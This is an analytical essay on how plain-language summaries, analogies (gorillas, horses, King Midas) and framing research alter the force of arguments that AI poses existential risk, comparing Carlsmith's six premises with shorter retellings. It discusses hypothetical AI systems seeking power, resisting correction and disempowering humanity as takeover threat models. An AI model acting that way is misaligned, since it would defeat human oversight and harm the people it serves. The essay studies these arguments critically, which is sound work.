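# How plain-language and historical retellings of AI risk arguments change their force and public opinion

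## The technical argument and the idea of framing

Some researchers hold that advanced artificial intelligence poses an existential risk, or x-risk, meaning that it could cause human extinction or a permanent and severe loss of human control over the future. The case for this risk was first made as a chain of technical premises, but most people have encountered it only as a restatement in everyday words or in terms of a familiar story, animal or historical event. A restatement can add to the argument or leave parts out, and it can sound more or less convincing than the original. Judging whether a restatement is fair requires some knowledge of the original argument and of what psychologists and political scientists have learned about the effects of wording.

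### One argument, premise by premise

There is no single canonical argument that AI is an existential risk. *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* (Grace and Young, 2024), a list published by the research group AI Impacts, includes several about what people might do with AI, such as inventing other dangerous technologies faster. Others are about the speed of change, competition, or developers not understanding the inner mechanisms of the systems they train. The tenth rests on expert opinion. Grace and Young warn that the arguments often use different concepts to describe the same route to the same disaster, so they are not ten separate bodies of evidence.

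First on the list is the argument from "competent non-aligned agents". Slightly shortened, it runs:

1. Humans will build AI systems that are agents, meaning that they pursue goals on their own.
2. Humans will not work out how to give these systems goals that fit with human welfare and human values.
3. People will build or select highly competent systems, which will therefore gain the power to achieve their goals.
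4. So AI systems will mainly control the future, and will direct it against long-run human welfare or values.

The trouble in the second step goes by the name of misalignment: an AI system pursues goals that its makers did not intend.

A fuller version, AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from competent non-aligned agents*, states two assumptions that the short one leaves implicit. The first is that humanity will eventually develop "superhuman AI", meaning AI that clearly outperforms every human at some tasks and that no human can beat at more than a few. This is a lower bar than superintelligence, which usually means AI that far exceeds humans at nearly all mental tasks. The second assumption is that nobody makes a special effort to reduce the risk. The argument describes the default course of events to help people decide whether to make that effort, and AI Impacts does not predict that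 nobody will.

The word "goal" also implies less here than it does in everyday use. AI Impacts calls a system goal-directed if it systematically chooses actions that make some states of the world more probable than others, which doesn't require desire or feeling. One reason to expect such systems is that goal-directed behaviour is useful and people will pay for it. Training may also produce it unintentionally. There are also theoretical arguments that a system with some goal-direction will tend to acquire more.

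The premise about bad goals needs the most support. Nobody has written down any person's goals, let alone humanity's, in a form that a developer could install. Most goals, if pursued without limit, give a system a reason to acquire knowledge and power, so even a modest departure from human goals can bring it into conflict with people. Harmful goals are also easy to find and can be profitable. AI Impacts gives the example of a system whose sole objective is to increase a company's revenue. It might serve the company well for a time, then go on accumulating resources with no regard for ethics, obeying only the laws that are still too expensive to break. Even a developer who had chosen a good goal would have no reliable way to give it to the system, because training may leave the system with a different one.

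AI Impacts describes a fast and a slow route to power. On the fast route, a single system, perhaps after a rapid cycle of self-improvement, is intelligent enough to design technologies that it uses to destroy humanity, which stands in its way. On the slow route, many systems gradually accumulate resources and influence, because greater intelligence brings more of both, until humans no longer decide anything important.

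AI Impacts calls the argument as a whole "suggestive but not watertight". That is a fair description, because the conclusion needs all three premises and doubts about each one compound. A reader who gives each premise an 80 per cent chance, assuming the earlier ones are true, should give the conclusion about 51 per cent (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). A reader who gives each premise 50 per cent should give the conclusion 12.5 per cent, about a quarter as much, though neither reader thinks any premise absurd. These figures are invented and cover only this one route to catastrophe, but they show how much the result depends on differences in confidence that a short retelling has no room for.

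The objections mostly concern those distinctions. On agency, AI Impacts points out that a creature can have goals without pursuing them zealously, as horses do, and that a horse is plausibly worth more to its owner than a version of it that optimised single-mindedly for something. On goals, people already differ widely in what they want, and an AI system trained to match a person's values might miss by less than people differ from one another. On power, AI systems should be compared with humans who have the latest technology, including other AI systems. More intelligence also doesn't always help. No machine can beat a competent human at tic-tac-toe, and nobody knows how much room for improvement there is in the skills that would decide a struggle for control. Power also depends on things other than intelligence, and AI systems may start with little of those.

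The most awkward objection is that corporations also pursue goals that may diverge from human welfare and are more competent than any individual, yet few people regard them as an existential risk. If the premises also imply that corporations will end humanity, the argument proves too much. A defender can reply that corporations consist of humans, who limit what the organisation can and will do. This reply is reasonable, but it adds a premise that needs its own argument.

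### From specialist texts to a mass audience

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the argument its best-known scholarly form in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). In a passage from chapter 8 that AI Impacts reproduces, he combines the ideas that the first superintelligence might get far enough ahead to shape the future alone (a "decisive strategic advantage"), that high intelligence can go with almost any final goal (the "orthogonality thesis"), and that most goals give an agent reason to gather resources ("instrumental convergence"). Because humans consist of useful atoms and depend on many more resources nearby, he concludes that the outcome "could easily be one in which humanity quickly becomes extinct". The book found many readers outside philosophy, but it was difficult for them, and Bostrom worded this conclusion cautiously.

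Later versions were written for a wider public. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement calling for the risk of extinction from AI to be treated as a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Leading researchers and the heads of the largest AI companies signed it. The statement contained no premises, so newspaper readers had only the comparison and the signatures to go by. In September 2025 Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book for general readers that explains many steps of the argument through parables. Its title is conditional, like the technical argument, but lacks qualifiers such as the "likely" and "by default" in AI Impacts' conclusion.

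### Same facts, different words

A reader who found the title alarming but the chain of premises only interesting might be responding to the title's wording or to a different claim that it makes. Research on framing offers a way to distinguish these explanations. In the strict sense, a framing effect is a change in judgement caused by how someone presents a matter rather than by new facts about it.

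Tversky and Kahneman (1981) gave the standard demonstration of framing in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*. They asked 152 respondents to imagine that the United States was preparing for a disease expected to kill 600 people, and to choose between two programmes. Programme A would save 200 people. Programme B offered a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. 72 per cent chose A. Another 155 respondents read the same story with the outcomes counted in deaths. Under programme C, 400 people would die. Programme D offered a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that 600 would. In this group 78 per cent chose D, although C is the same programme as A, and D the same as B.

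Tversky and Kahneman's explanation is that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, and that each additional life saved or lost affects them less than the one before. The word "saved" sets the reference point at 600 deaths, so people see the outcomes as gains. Saving 600 people feels less than three times as good as saving 200, so they prefer saving 200 for certain to a one-third chance of saving 600. The word "die" sets the reference point at no deaths, so people see the outcomes as losses. Losing 600 people feels less than one and a half times as bad as losing 400, so they prefer a two-thirds chance of losing 600 to a certain loss of 400. Tversky and Kahneman's full theory also covers how people weigh probabilities.

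Entman (1993), in *Framing*, gave communication research a much broader definition. To frame is to pick out "some aspects of a perceived reality" and make them stand out in a text, to promote a view of what the problem is, what causes it, how to judge it morally, or what to do about it. In his example, the "cold war" frame, American news media presented certain foreign civil wars as problems caused by communist rebels, condemned the rebels as atheistic aggressors and recommended American support for the other side. Entman added that what a frame leaves out may matter as much as what it includes.

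Entman used the disease problem to illustrate his definition, but the two ideas are distinct. Druckman (2001), in *The Implications of Framing Effects for Citizen Competence*, separates equivalency effects, which arise from logically identical wordings, from emphasis effects, which arise when a speaker draws attention to some relevant considerations rather than others. In the mid-1970s, between 44 and 48 per cent of Americans would "not allow" a Communist to give a speech, while only about 22 per cent would "forbid" it, which looks like an equivalency effect. If people support spending on the poor when one speaker describes it as a chance to get ahead, but oppose it when another describes it as a cause of higher taxes, that is an emphasis effect, because the two descriptions mention different consequences.

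Some cases are hard to classify, such as an old survey question Druckman discusses on whether the United States should admit reporters from Communist countries. Only 36 per cent agreed when they met the question on its own, but 73 per cent did so after first answering whether a Communist country should admit American reporters. The wording was the same, but respondents who had answered the other question first had fairness in mind.

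### Why most restatements change the content

Brugman (2025), in *Equivalence and emphasis frames*, reports that about nine in ten of the frames in experiments on political communication are emphasis frames, among which she counts metaphors. Restatements of AI risk arguments also tend to be emphasis frames, because an equivalent restatement would have to preserve every premise and every degree of confidence. This is rarely easy except with a bare number. A 5 per cent chance of catastrophe is the same forecast as a 95 per cent chance of avoiding it. Even then, the wording may convey more than the forecast because, as Brugman notes, a speaker's choice between two equivalent wordings can show listeners which side the speaker is on.

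In AI Impacts' drafts, changes in wording are hard to separate from changes in content. An earlier version of the argument was titled *Argument for AI x-risk from effective malign agents*. Its opening description of the danger is almost the same as in the later version, but "malign" suggests ill will, while the later term, "non-aligned", suggests only a mismatch. That change is mostly one of wording. But AI Impacts' *List of arguments that AI poses an existential risk*, an earlier version of the 2024 list, had hedged premises: the goals of AI systems "may tend to be bad", and there is "some chance" that the future will go against human interests. In the 2024 list, humans "won't figure out" how to make the goals compatible, and AI systems will control the future. The topic and the order of the steps are the same, but the claim is stronger. A reader who found the 2024 version more worrying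 than the draft would have been responding to a difference in content, whether or not the evidence for the stronger claim had improved.

For this reason, a shift in opinion after a retelling does not by itself show that people are gullible. Someone who had never considered that a system might competently pursue the wrong goal, and who becomes more concerned on hearing it, has learned something. *The Psychology of Framing* (Flusberg, Holmes and colleagues, 2024), a large review of the field, treats framing effects in general as a sensible response to messages that communicate different information. This is persuasive for emphasis frames but rather less so for the disease problem, where respondents had all the numbers in front of them. It also does not resolve Entman's worry, because a listener can respond sensibly to every message and still end up with a lopsided view if nobody mentions the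 objections.

The size of these effects depends on what researchers measure. *Real, but Limited* (2022), a meta-analysis of framing experiments on political subjects, found negligible effects on behaviour, and small effects in the more realistic studies where people encountered competing frames. According to a summary by PoliSciData, a political-science teaching site, its 138 experiments showed medium-sized effects on attitudes and emotions. A single message is therefore likely to move opinions further in an experiment than in a public debate where opponents respond.

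### Force, and the parts of an analogy

A restatement can be convincing without being good evidence. Its apparent force is how convincing it seems to the person who hears it, and its evidential force is how far it should change a careful listener's estimate of the risk. The difference is easiest to see in analogies, which use a familiar case (the source) to illuminate another (the target, here AI). *Narrative Frames* (Stone, 2026), a study of metaphors in AI policy, describes how such comparisons highlight some aspects of the target and obscure others.

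In the picture caption beside their first argument, Grace and Young ask whether humans, who increasingly lose games to the best AI systems, will also lose out if AI becomes as adept in the real world. This comparison between a game and the future of humanity seems strong because many people know that computers beat champions at chess, but it is weaker as evidence. Victories at chess lend some support to the premise about competence but none to the premise about goals, because the rules of chess already make the machine an opponent. The comparison assumes that AI systems would be opponents in the real world too, which is the point in dispute.

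Reassuring comparisons need the same check. The horse is a useful creature that has goals but doesn't pursue them zealously, so it refutes the claim that any useful agent must be zealous. But horses are less intelligent than their riders, and superhuman AI would not be less intelligent than its users, so the comparison doesn't support expecting such AI to be docile.

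## What is lost and added when the argument is put in plain words

A plain-language version of the argument can differ a good deal from the original even without analogies to chess games or horses. Writers who simplify it replace technical terms, merge premises, and drop conditions and probabilities. Some also give the machine a motive or make the conclusion more definite. These changes are easiest to see by comparison with a version whose author numbered his premises and stated how likely he thought each one was.

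### Six premises and two sentences

Carlsmith wrote such a version, *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), while working at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation. It concerns AI systems with three properties. They outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power today, such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion. They make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives. Their models of the world represent fairly accurately what would follow from gaining power over people. Like Bostrom, Carlsmith expects such systems to have a reason to seek power by default. He divided the argument for catastrophe into six premises and estimated the probability of each, assuming the earlier ones were true.

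The Center for AI Safety, the non-profit that published the one-sentence statement of 2023, also has a guide called *How to discuss AI Risks*. Under its advice to skip the jargon, the guide gives the argument in only two sentences. The first is that many experts believe people will soon create AIs far smarter and more powerful than humans. The second is that this is "concerning" because there is "a good chance" that people will be unable to control them.

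| Carlsmith's premise (by 2070) | His probability in 2021 | In the Center's two sentences |
|---|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems. | 65% | Survives, as something that many experts expect "soon" |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build and deploy them. | 80% | Implied, since people "will" create them |
| 3. Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that would, but that look attractive enough to deploy. | 40% | Implied by the difficulty of control, without the reason for it |
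| 4. Some deployed systems seek power in unintended ways and together cause more than $1 trillion of damage. | 65% | Loss of control survives; power-seeking and the amount of damage vanish |
| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered. | 40% | Vanishes |
| 6. That disempowerment is an existential catastrophe. | 95% | Vanishes; the situation is "concerning" |

Multiplying the six probabilities gives 0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.051, or about a 5 per cent chance of this kind of catastrophe by 2070. Carlsmith called the estimate highly unstable. When he tried low and high values for the premises, the result ranged from about 1 to 40 per cent. In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10 per cent, without giving new figures for the separate premises.

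The Center's two sentences give no probability. "A good chance" could mean one in five or four in five, and the event is vague as well. Carlsmith's 2021 figures imply a 26 per cent chance (0.40 × 0.65) that such systems get out of control on the scale of his fourth premise, if they are feasible and the incentives to build them are strong. Under the same conditions, the chance that they go on to disempower humanity permanently is about 10 per cent. Both outcomes count as losing control, and a listener can't tell which one the speaker means. The Center does, however, advise speakers to avoid hyperbole, admit uncertainty and expand on the two sentences if necessary. A speaker who follows the whole guide will therefore give a fuller account, but many listeners will hear only the two sentences.

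The missing premises matter because informed people disagree about them. In *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, Carlsmith (2023) reports that the forecasting company Good Judgment put his argument to superforecasters, people with a strong record of predicting events. They gave the first three premises 80, 90 and 58 per cent, all higher than his own figures, and the last three 25, 5 and 40 per cent, all much lower. The first three multiply to about 42 per cent for the superforecasters and 21 per cent for Carlsmith. The superforecasters therefore thought it twice as likely as he did that people would be able and eager to build powerful systems that are hard to make safe, yet they put the overall risk at 1 per cent against his 5. The Center's two sentences mostly cover the part of the argument that the superforecasters found more likely than Carlsmith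 did.

Leaving premises implied can hide disagreements just as large. Among earlier reviewers of Carlsmith's report, David Thorstad gave the third premise a probability of 0.1 per cent, while Nate Soares gave a similar premise 95 per cent. The sixth premise, that permanent disempowerment would be a catastrophe, is substantially a matter of ethics, as Carlsmith observes, and some people might approve of a future directed by AI systems. A speaker who simply calls the loss of control "concerning" does not raise this ethical question.

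### New words for old terms

The Center for AI Safety also suggests replacing "existential risk" with "human extinction" or "worst-case outcomes". Extinction is easier to picture, but it is a narrower category. Carlsmith defines an existential catastrophe as an event that drastically reduces the value of the futures realistically open to human civilisation. People could survive such an event in large numbers but never again decide anything important. Extinction therefore cannot be more probable than existential catastrophe, and a speaker who switches to "extinction" but keeps the same probability is making a stronger claim.

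The difference affects how strong an objection is. In Scientific American, a scientist at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, describes a project that began from the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, because humans are too adaptable, numerous and dispersed. This is a serious objection to the claim about extinction but a much weaker one to Carlsmith's fifth premise, because a dispersed and adaptable population can still lose power.

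The Center replaces "AI alignment" with "keeping AIs under human control", which also means something different. A developer could control a badly misaligned system by limiting what it can do or where it can act, and a system could in principle share human goals without anyone being able to switch it off. The substitution is probably harmless in a first conversation, but it becomes a problem when someone asks why control should be difficult, because the answer involves the system's goals, which the new phrase leaves out.

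Specialists also change the argument when they reword it. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) matches Carlsmith's premises with its own shorter claims in an appendix. The appendix lists as a separate precondition that some AI systems will have "situational awareness", meaning that they can recognise that they are AI systems and tell whether they are in training or in use. The two sets of claims are closely related but not identical, according to a note above the table, and popular versions rarely include such a note.

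### Motives supplied and events blurred

The Center's two sentences leave out power-seeking, but other plain versions present it as ambition. *Simpler explanations of AGI risk* is a conversation template posted on a discussion forum. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do a broad range of tasks about as well as people can. The template opens with the question of why something smarter than us wouldn't "become our overlord". It compares AI to a new species with its own goals, and predicts that the system will outsmart people and do whatever it wants.

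Carlsmith's argument also contains an agent with goals, so that idea is not new in the template. But "overlord" suggests a wish to rule, and in Carlsmith's account power is only a means to other objectives, so a system could harm people without hating them. The opening question also shifts the burden of proof to the listener. Carlsmith has to give reasons for thinking that systems will seek power and succeed, whereas the template's listener has to give reasons why they wouldn't.

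The template advises speakers not to get "dragged into details", such as what "smarter" means. This may help keep a short conversation friendly, but it also removes a distinction the argument depends on. Carlsmith's first premise requires AI to beat the best humans only at certain tasks that bring power. A listener might accept that premise but reject the idea of a machine that is better at everything. The template does keep some uncertainty, since it says that nobody knows how long any of this will take and that humanity isn't doomed.

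A short retelling can still include the probabilities. *Power-seeking AI and existential risk*, a digest of Carlsmith's report, gives the method, the 5 per cent result, the date of 2070 and the later revision within a paragraph. But it describes the figure too broadly, as the chance that advanced AI will cause an existential catastrophe. Carlsmith was estimating only catastrophes from misaligned systems that seek power, and he excluded cases in which AI gives the wrong people too much power. The opening of another digest, a forum post headed *Summary*, explains more clearly why a system with unintended goals might want influence, weapons and money, but gives no figure for how likely this is.

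Press reports often give a probability without making clear which outcome it refers to. Journalists and researchers use "p(doom)" for a person's stated probability that AI will cause human extinction or severe disempowerment. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), which quotes the safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy's figure of 99.99 per cent, warns that some people mean literal extinction by "doom", while others include the collapse of civilisation or a loss of control over society. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) places the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10 to 20 per cent chance of extinction near Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei's estimate of a 25 per cent chance that things go "really, really badly". These figures don't show that Amodei is more worried than Hinton. One person could hold both views, since extinction is only one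 of the ways things could go really badly.

### How the technical version frames the risk

Some readers think that presenting the argument as six premises makes the risk look too small. In *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, a forum thread about Carlsmith's report, one commenter pointed out that a 5 per cent risk amounts to 95 per cent confidence that no such disaster will happen by 2070, which the commenter thought was an awful lot of confidence. The same estimate can seem alarming as a risk of catastrophe and rash as an assurance of safety.

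Carlsmith acknowledges three problems with multiplying the probabilities of premises. First, when people judge a later premise, they may not fully imagine that the earlier ones have come true. Second, they may be reluctant to give any premise a very high probability, in which case adding premises lowers the product. Someone who never gives a premise more than 90 per cent can give a three-premise argument at most 73 per cent and a six-premise argument at most 53 per cent. Third, the product is only a lower bound, because catastrophe could happen even if one of the premises is false.

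To check for such effects, he rewrote the argument with three premises: that such systems become feasible (65 per cent), that safe ones are much harder to build than dangerous but attractive ones (35 per cent), and that deployed systems then disempower humanity on a catastrophic scale (20 per cent). The result was again about 5 per cent. He also rewrote it as a series of ways things could turn out well, and estimated the chance of safety at about 95 per cent. This is weak evidence that the format makes no difference because, as he admits, he was trying to keep his answers consistent and was used to thinking in terms of six premises.

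The superforecasters provide a slightly better test because they estimated the overall risk as well as the probability of each premise. Their median estimate of the overall risk was 1 per cent, but their median estimates for the six premises multiply to only about 0.2 per cent. Part of this gap may come from the method of calculation, since the product of a group's medians need not equal the median of its members' products. But critics of long chains of premises would predict a gap in this direction.

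In *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, Eli Lifland argues that Carlsmith's framing may systematically push readers towards low estimates of the risk. Carlsmith asks what would have to go wrong for a catastrophe to occur, which makes disaster look like the outcome that requires many conditions. Lifland would prefer to ask what humanity must do to reach a state in which catastrophe is extremely unlikely, because safety then looks like the outcome that requires them.

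Carlsmith replies to such worries that compressing an argument into a few premises can hide how many things must be true at once, and that some outcomes really do have many conditions. This seems right, though it doesn't settle which of the two questions is better. His point also applies to the Center's two sentences, which avoid the bias against long chains only because they leave out most of the chain.

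### Three ways to simplify badly

A short version of an argument can still be hard to understand. *The Best Lay Argument is not a Simple English Yud Essay*, a forum post whose title refers to Eliezer Yudkowsky, describes three ways this happens. Writers shorten the text without adapting its concepts for people new to them, keep details that distract from the main point, or compress the wording until it no longer sounds like something a person would say. As an example of the last fault, the post gives a passage about orangutans that uses "control" in a sense rarely heard outside specialist circles.

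The example of unadapted concepts comes from Grace and Young's list, and concerns the argument that nobody understands how AI systems work. The author expected most people to understand every word of its second point individually, "but not together". The rewritten version has four steps:

1. Until now, people have mostly developed technology by understanding the systems on which it depends.
2. Today's AI systems come from machine learning, in which a computer learns to produce the desired outputs without anybody telling it how. People often have no idea why the system behaves as it does.
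3. Because of this, the system could easily behave in unpredictable and unwanted ways.
4. If the system is powerful, the consequences could be catastrophic.

This translation is good. The second step explains the process instead of naming it, and the last keeps both its condition and the word "could". The first step is more doubtful. A critic could answer that people have often used things safely without knowing how they work, as when they brewed beer for thousands of years before anyone knew what yeast did.

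The rewritten argument also supports a weaker conclusion than Carlsmith's. It doesn't mention goals or power-seeking, so the danger it describes resembles a fault in a machine. Carlsmith points out that contamination from a nuclear accident is hard to clean up but doesn't resist the cleanup, while a power-seeking system would work against the people trying to correct it. A listener who understood all four steps might reasonably conclude that AI needs the same testing as aircraft, but Carlsmith's argument implies that such testing may not be enough.

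A poster for PauseAI, a campaign group, included a detail meant to explain how AGI differs from a narrow system such as a chess program. The author's partner took it to mean that an AGI is an AI that makes a chess AI. An AGI might be able to do that, but it is distinguished by the breadth of tasks it can perform. The detail was removed to correct the misunderstanding, even though it was true.

The author had not tested any of these versions and relied on instinct and conversations with people outside the field. One reader of the post thought even "outputs" was a programmer's word, and preferred a version by Claude, Anthropic's AI model, in which developers tweak a system until it does "what we want". Another, a drama teacher who regularly sees about a hundred people, guessed that ten of them would understand the examples with 20 seconds of attention, and the author found that figure believable.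 It is only a guess, but it suggests that a restatement can seem plain to people who write about AI and still be too hard for most of its intended audience. Experiments on short arguments are better evidence than either person's intuition.

### Whether the core was simple all along

Some people who worry about AI think the argument loses little when put plainly. A commenter in an online debate about slowing AI development says the core of the case is that it seems plausibly unsafe to build something far smarter than us. On this view, the stranger arguments serve mainly to answer people who say that such AI won't arrive in their lifetimes, that minds far above the human level are impossible, that software can't affect the physical world, or that some easy fix will make the systems safe. *The Basic Case For Doom* similarly argues that the parables and complex metaphors in Yudkowsky's writing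 can obscure an argument of just a few steps, none of them obviously wrong.

Linch (2026) put this idea into practice in *The case for AI catastrophe, in four steps*, which tries to make the case as simply as possible. The steps take about 75 words. The first is that the largest technology companies are building intelligences that will surpass humans at almost all economically and militarily relevant tasks. The second is that many of these intelligences will pursue goals in the real world. The third is that nobody can specify what they will want or verify what they will do, because developers grow and shape them instead of programming them. The fourth is that "this can all end very badly."

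The explanation of those steps was much longer. Linch planned to write 1,000 to 1,200 words but wrote about 2,500, according to Linch's comments under *The simplest case for AI catastrophe* (2026), a forum copy of the essay. In separate notes, Linch (2026) admits that the essay has unnecessary details, some jargon and explicit replies to objections that an ideal introduction would have prevented without the reader noticing. The section on goals, for example, is partly for readers who imagine future AI as a better chatbot. Linch replies that a superhuman adviser to a factory would be useful, but a system that could run the whole factory would be more useful, so companies will want to build one.

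This experience partly supports the view that the technical material consists of answers to objections. But most of the objections on the commenter's list deny Carlsmith's premises. Someone who says that such AI is far off doubts the first premise, and someone who expects an easy fix doubts the third. The belief that software can't affect the physical world is a reason to doubt the fifth. Linch's factory example defends the second. The simple thought needed these premises from the start, and the objectors have only noticed them. A related reply to *The Basic Case For Doom* is that a step can be far from obviously wrong and still be more likely false than true, as Carlsmith thought his third premise was in 2021.

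An argument is easier to keep simple when its conclusion is weak. Lovre's *A simple argument that AI poses nontrivial danger* has only two premises: AI is likely to change every aspect of life extremely quickly, and rapid change is hard to steer, particularly when it involves new technology and powerful parties with conflicting interests. It concludes that the change could turn out very badly for people, and explicitly makes no claim about how likely this is. The argument doesn't depend on superintelligence or power-seeking, so people who reject both can accept it. For the same reason, it can't establish that AI is more dangerous than other rapid changes, or which precautions would help.

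Linch's essay falls between Lovre's argument and Carlsmith's in how much uncertainty it expresses. One reader praised its fourth step for saying that things "can" end badly, where others say that they will. Linch replied that the essay was deliberately less hedged than usual, because readers enjoy confident prose more. Its explanation of the fourth step asserts that minds with different aims and greater ability "will reshape the world to suit their purposes, not ours". That sentence covers Carlsmith's fourth and fifth premises, to which he gave probabilities of 65 and 40 per cent. Whether readers remember a possibility or a prediction will depend on whether they remember the step or its explanation.

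In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, a reply to critics of their company, Mechanize, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) complain that there is "no standard argument to respond to". They have an interest in saying so, but the short versions partly support them. Lovre's argument depends on the speed of change, Linch's on goals, and the rewritten argument about machine learning on ignorance. Refuting one would not refute the others, which makes the general worry harder to dismiss. It also makes the worry harder to test, because a defender who is losing one argument can switch to another without saying so.

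### Stories that pass the "mom test"

Even a clear argument may leave a listener asking how the disaster would happen. In Freethink's *If we're going to label AI an "extinction risk"*, an AI professor made this complaint about the 2023 statement. He wrote that the signatories had offered no tangible scenario, and so left readers with a general sense of alarm and nothing to do about it. Speakers who want to offer a scenario have to choose one, and there is some disagreement about how to choose.

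One proposal in online discussions is the "mom test", which is whether the speaker's mother would believe the story. The contributor who defended it wanted scenarios without biological weapons or boiling oceans, since conventional methods are more believable. The contributor also avoided stories in which an AI system talks people into helping it, because the contributor's mother was sure she would never do what a machine told her, even though the contributor thought she was wrong.

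Another participant objected that human societies really are vulnerable to biological weapons and that leaving them out gives up too much. In this person's experience, British civil servants took the threat seriously in 2023. The defender of the test agreed that the threat was real but said this was beside the point. A mother who has to be convinced about engineered diseases before she can be convinced about AI has two unfamiliar things to accept, so the defender thought it better to rest the case on neither.

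This advice is practical for a speaker with five minutes, but it selects stories only by how convincing they seem. Listeners judge what is plausible by past disasters, and societies have built most of their defences against those. If AI is dangerous mainly through new methods, a speaker who uses only familiar ones will describe the scenarios that are easiest to prevent. Listeners may then reasonably object that the police or the army would step in, and come away less worried than the better argument would warrant. Each added detail also makes a story less probable than the general claim it illustrates, even when the detail makes the story easier to believe.

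Some changes made to sound more plausible do improve the argument. Other participants thought a story in which people hand industry and weapons to AI out of greed and fear of falling behind sounds more natural than one in which the technical problem just happens to be very hard. Greed and competition are already part of Carlsmith's argument, in the premise about incentives and in his discussion of why some developers would take risks that others avoid. The Center's two sentences leave them out, so the story these participants found more natural is also more complete.

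A reader commenting on the post about failed simplifications went further and suggested appealing to the fear of dictatorship instead. Self-improving AI is hard to understand, the reader argued, but everyone already understands that a dictator with AI servants would no longer need to keep any subordinates happy. The reader thought that in reality the AI would depose the dictator too, but saw no need to convince people of that if the fear of dictatorship would produce the same policies. The policies might differ, because people who fear only a dictator have no reason to object when an elected government or a well-meaning company builds the same system. Carlsmith's argument applies to those builders as well.

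## Comparisons with animals, children and old tales

A speaker who can't find a disaster scenario that the audience will believe can use an example they already know, such as gorillas, which survive only where people let them, or King Midas, who got exactly what he asked for. These comparisons take a few seconds to recall and usually make one premise of the technical argument easy to accept. Listeners may not notice that the other premises still need support.

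### Gorillas, orangutans and a second species

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, made the best-known animal comparison in his book *Human Compatible* (2019). He writes that about ten million years ago the ancestors of today's gorillas accidentally created the lineage that led to humans, and that gorillas now have "essentially no future beyond that which we deign to allow". His "gorilla problem" is whether humans can keep their supremacy and autonomy alongside much more intelligent machines.

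In the gorilla comparison, humans stand to AI as gorillas stand to humans. Gorillas are stronger than people, so the comparison makes it easy to accept that intelligence gives power even to the physically weaker side. But it gives no reason to expect AI systems to have harmful goals. Gorillas also differ from AI developers because they did not choose what humans would want, test early humans or decide whether to release them.

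AI Impacts turns the same idea into a chain of premises, the "second species argument". Slightly shortened, it runs:

1. Humans dominate other animals mainly because of their superior cognitive and coordination abilities.
2. If another "species" with greater abilities appears, it will come to dominate humans in the same way.
3. AI will essentially be such a species.
4. Therefore AI will dominate humans.

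The gorilla comparison is easier to dispute when it is written out as premises. One objection on AI Impacts' list is that humans may owe their position more to culture, which lets them store and share information, than to individual brains. AI systems learn from the same store of writing, which weakens this objection. Another objection is that intelligence doesn't generally go with dominance among animals. Elephants are much more intelligent than beetles, but it isn't clear that elephants have dominated beetles. This objection is harder to answer because it leaves humans as the only clear case. One case can show that intelligence sometimes brings dominance, but not that it will do so again, as the second premise claims. AI Impacts also notes that dominance need not end in extinction, and gives former colonies as an example.

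The word "species" also implies common descent and a drive, produced by natural selection, to survive and reproduce. AI systems may have no such drive and no shared goal. For example, two copies of the chess program Stockfish will each play to beat the other, although their code is identical.

Grace and Young illustrate the argument with an orangutan that uses a stick to control juice while humans control the orangutan. They then ask whether orangutans should have felt safe inventing humans. The critic who disliked this use of "control" proposed a rewrite with a chimpanzee, which is less unusual and more closely related to us. In it, the critic explains that humans dominate chimpanzees because humans are more intelligent, gives examples, and asks whether chimpanzees are better off because a more intelligent species exists.

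The rewrite is easier to follow, but Grace and Young ask about a decision to create something, and the rewrite covers only the result. One reader preferred the original for this reason, because it prompts people to consider that they may be inventing something as far above them in power as they are above chimpanzees. Another expected people who aren't used to thought experiments to reply that orangutans can't invent humans. They would be right that this part of the comparison is false, though the reply sounds obtuse. Removing the falsehood also removes the decision that the argument is supposed to inform.

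One reader objected more broadly that the evolution of apes into humans differs so much from the training of AI systems that the comparison provides roughly no evidence about AI. A defender can reply that the comparison was only meant to show that greater intelligence can bring power, wherever the intelligence came from. The reply works for that modest claim, but the objection still holds for claims about an AI's goals. The gorilla example should change the mind of someone who thought that physical strength or numbers always decide which species has power. Most adults already know that humans keep gorillas in zoos, so the comparison seems strong to them but gives them little new evidence.

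Defenders of AI risk arguments have to address the question of goals again when someone points out that humans have let many animals live. *Book Review*, a review of Yudkowsky and Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in the online AI publication Transformer, says that they have no compelling explanation for why humans keep monkeys around. A reader replied that human activity endangers more than half of all primate species as a side effect, which suggests that people have valued timber and farmland more than monkeys.

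An answer on the book's website, *But we still have horses. Why wouldn't AI keep us around?*, compares humans to horses. After its peak around 1910, the horse population fell by more than 80 per cent as cars replaced them. The remaining horses survived because they were still useful or because people loved them. Yudkowsky and Soares think humans couldn't stay useful to a superintelligence, which would find better uses for their matter and energy, so human survival would depend on whether it cared about people. The comparison illustrates well how much a species can lose without anyone wishing it harm, but it isn't evidence about whether AI systems will care.

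Conitzer's *Ant-Aligned Humans* reverses the usual animal comparison by imagining humans who serve ants. These humans do what the ants would want, as defined by the ants' own concepts. They never develop a theory of infectious disease, so when a serious disease strikes, they don't know what to do. The example makes it easy to accept that an AI system could do just what people want and still let them down. The comparison is weaker in one respect, because people, unlike ants, can learn about a possibility they had never considered and then ask for it.

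### Evolution as the trainer

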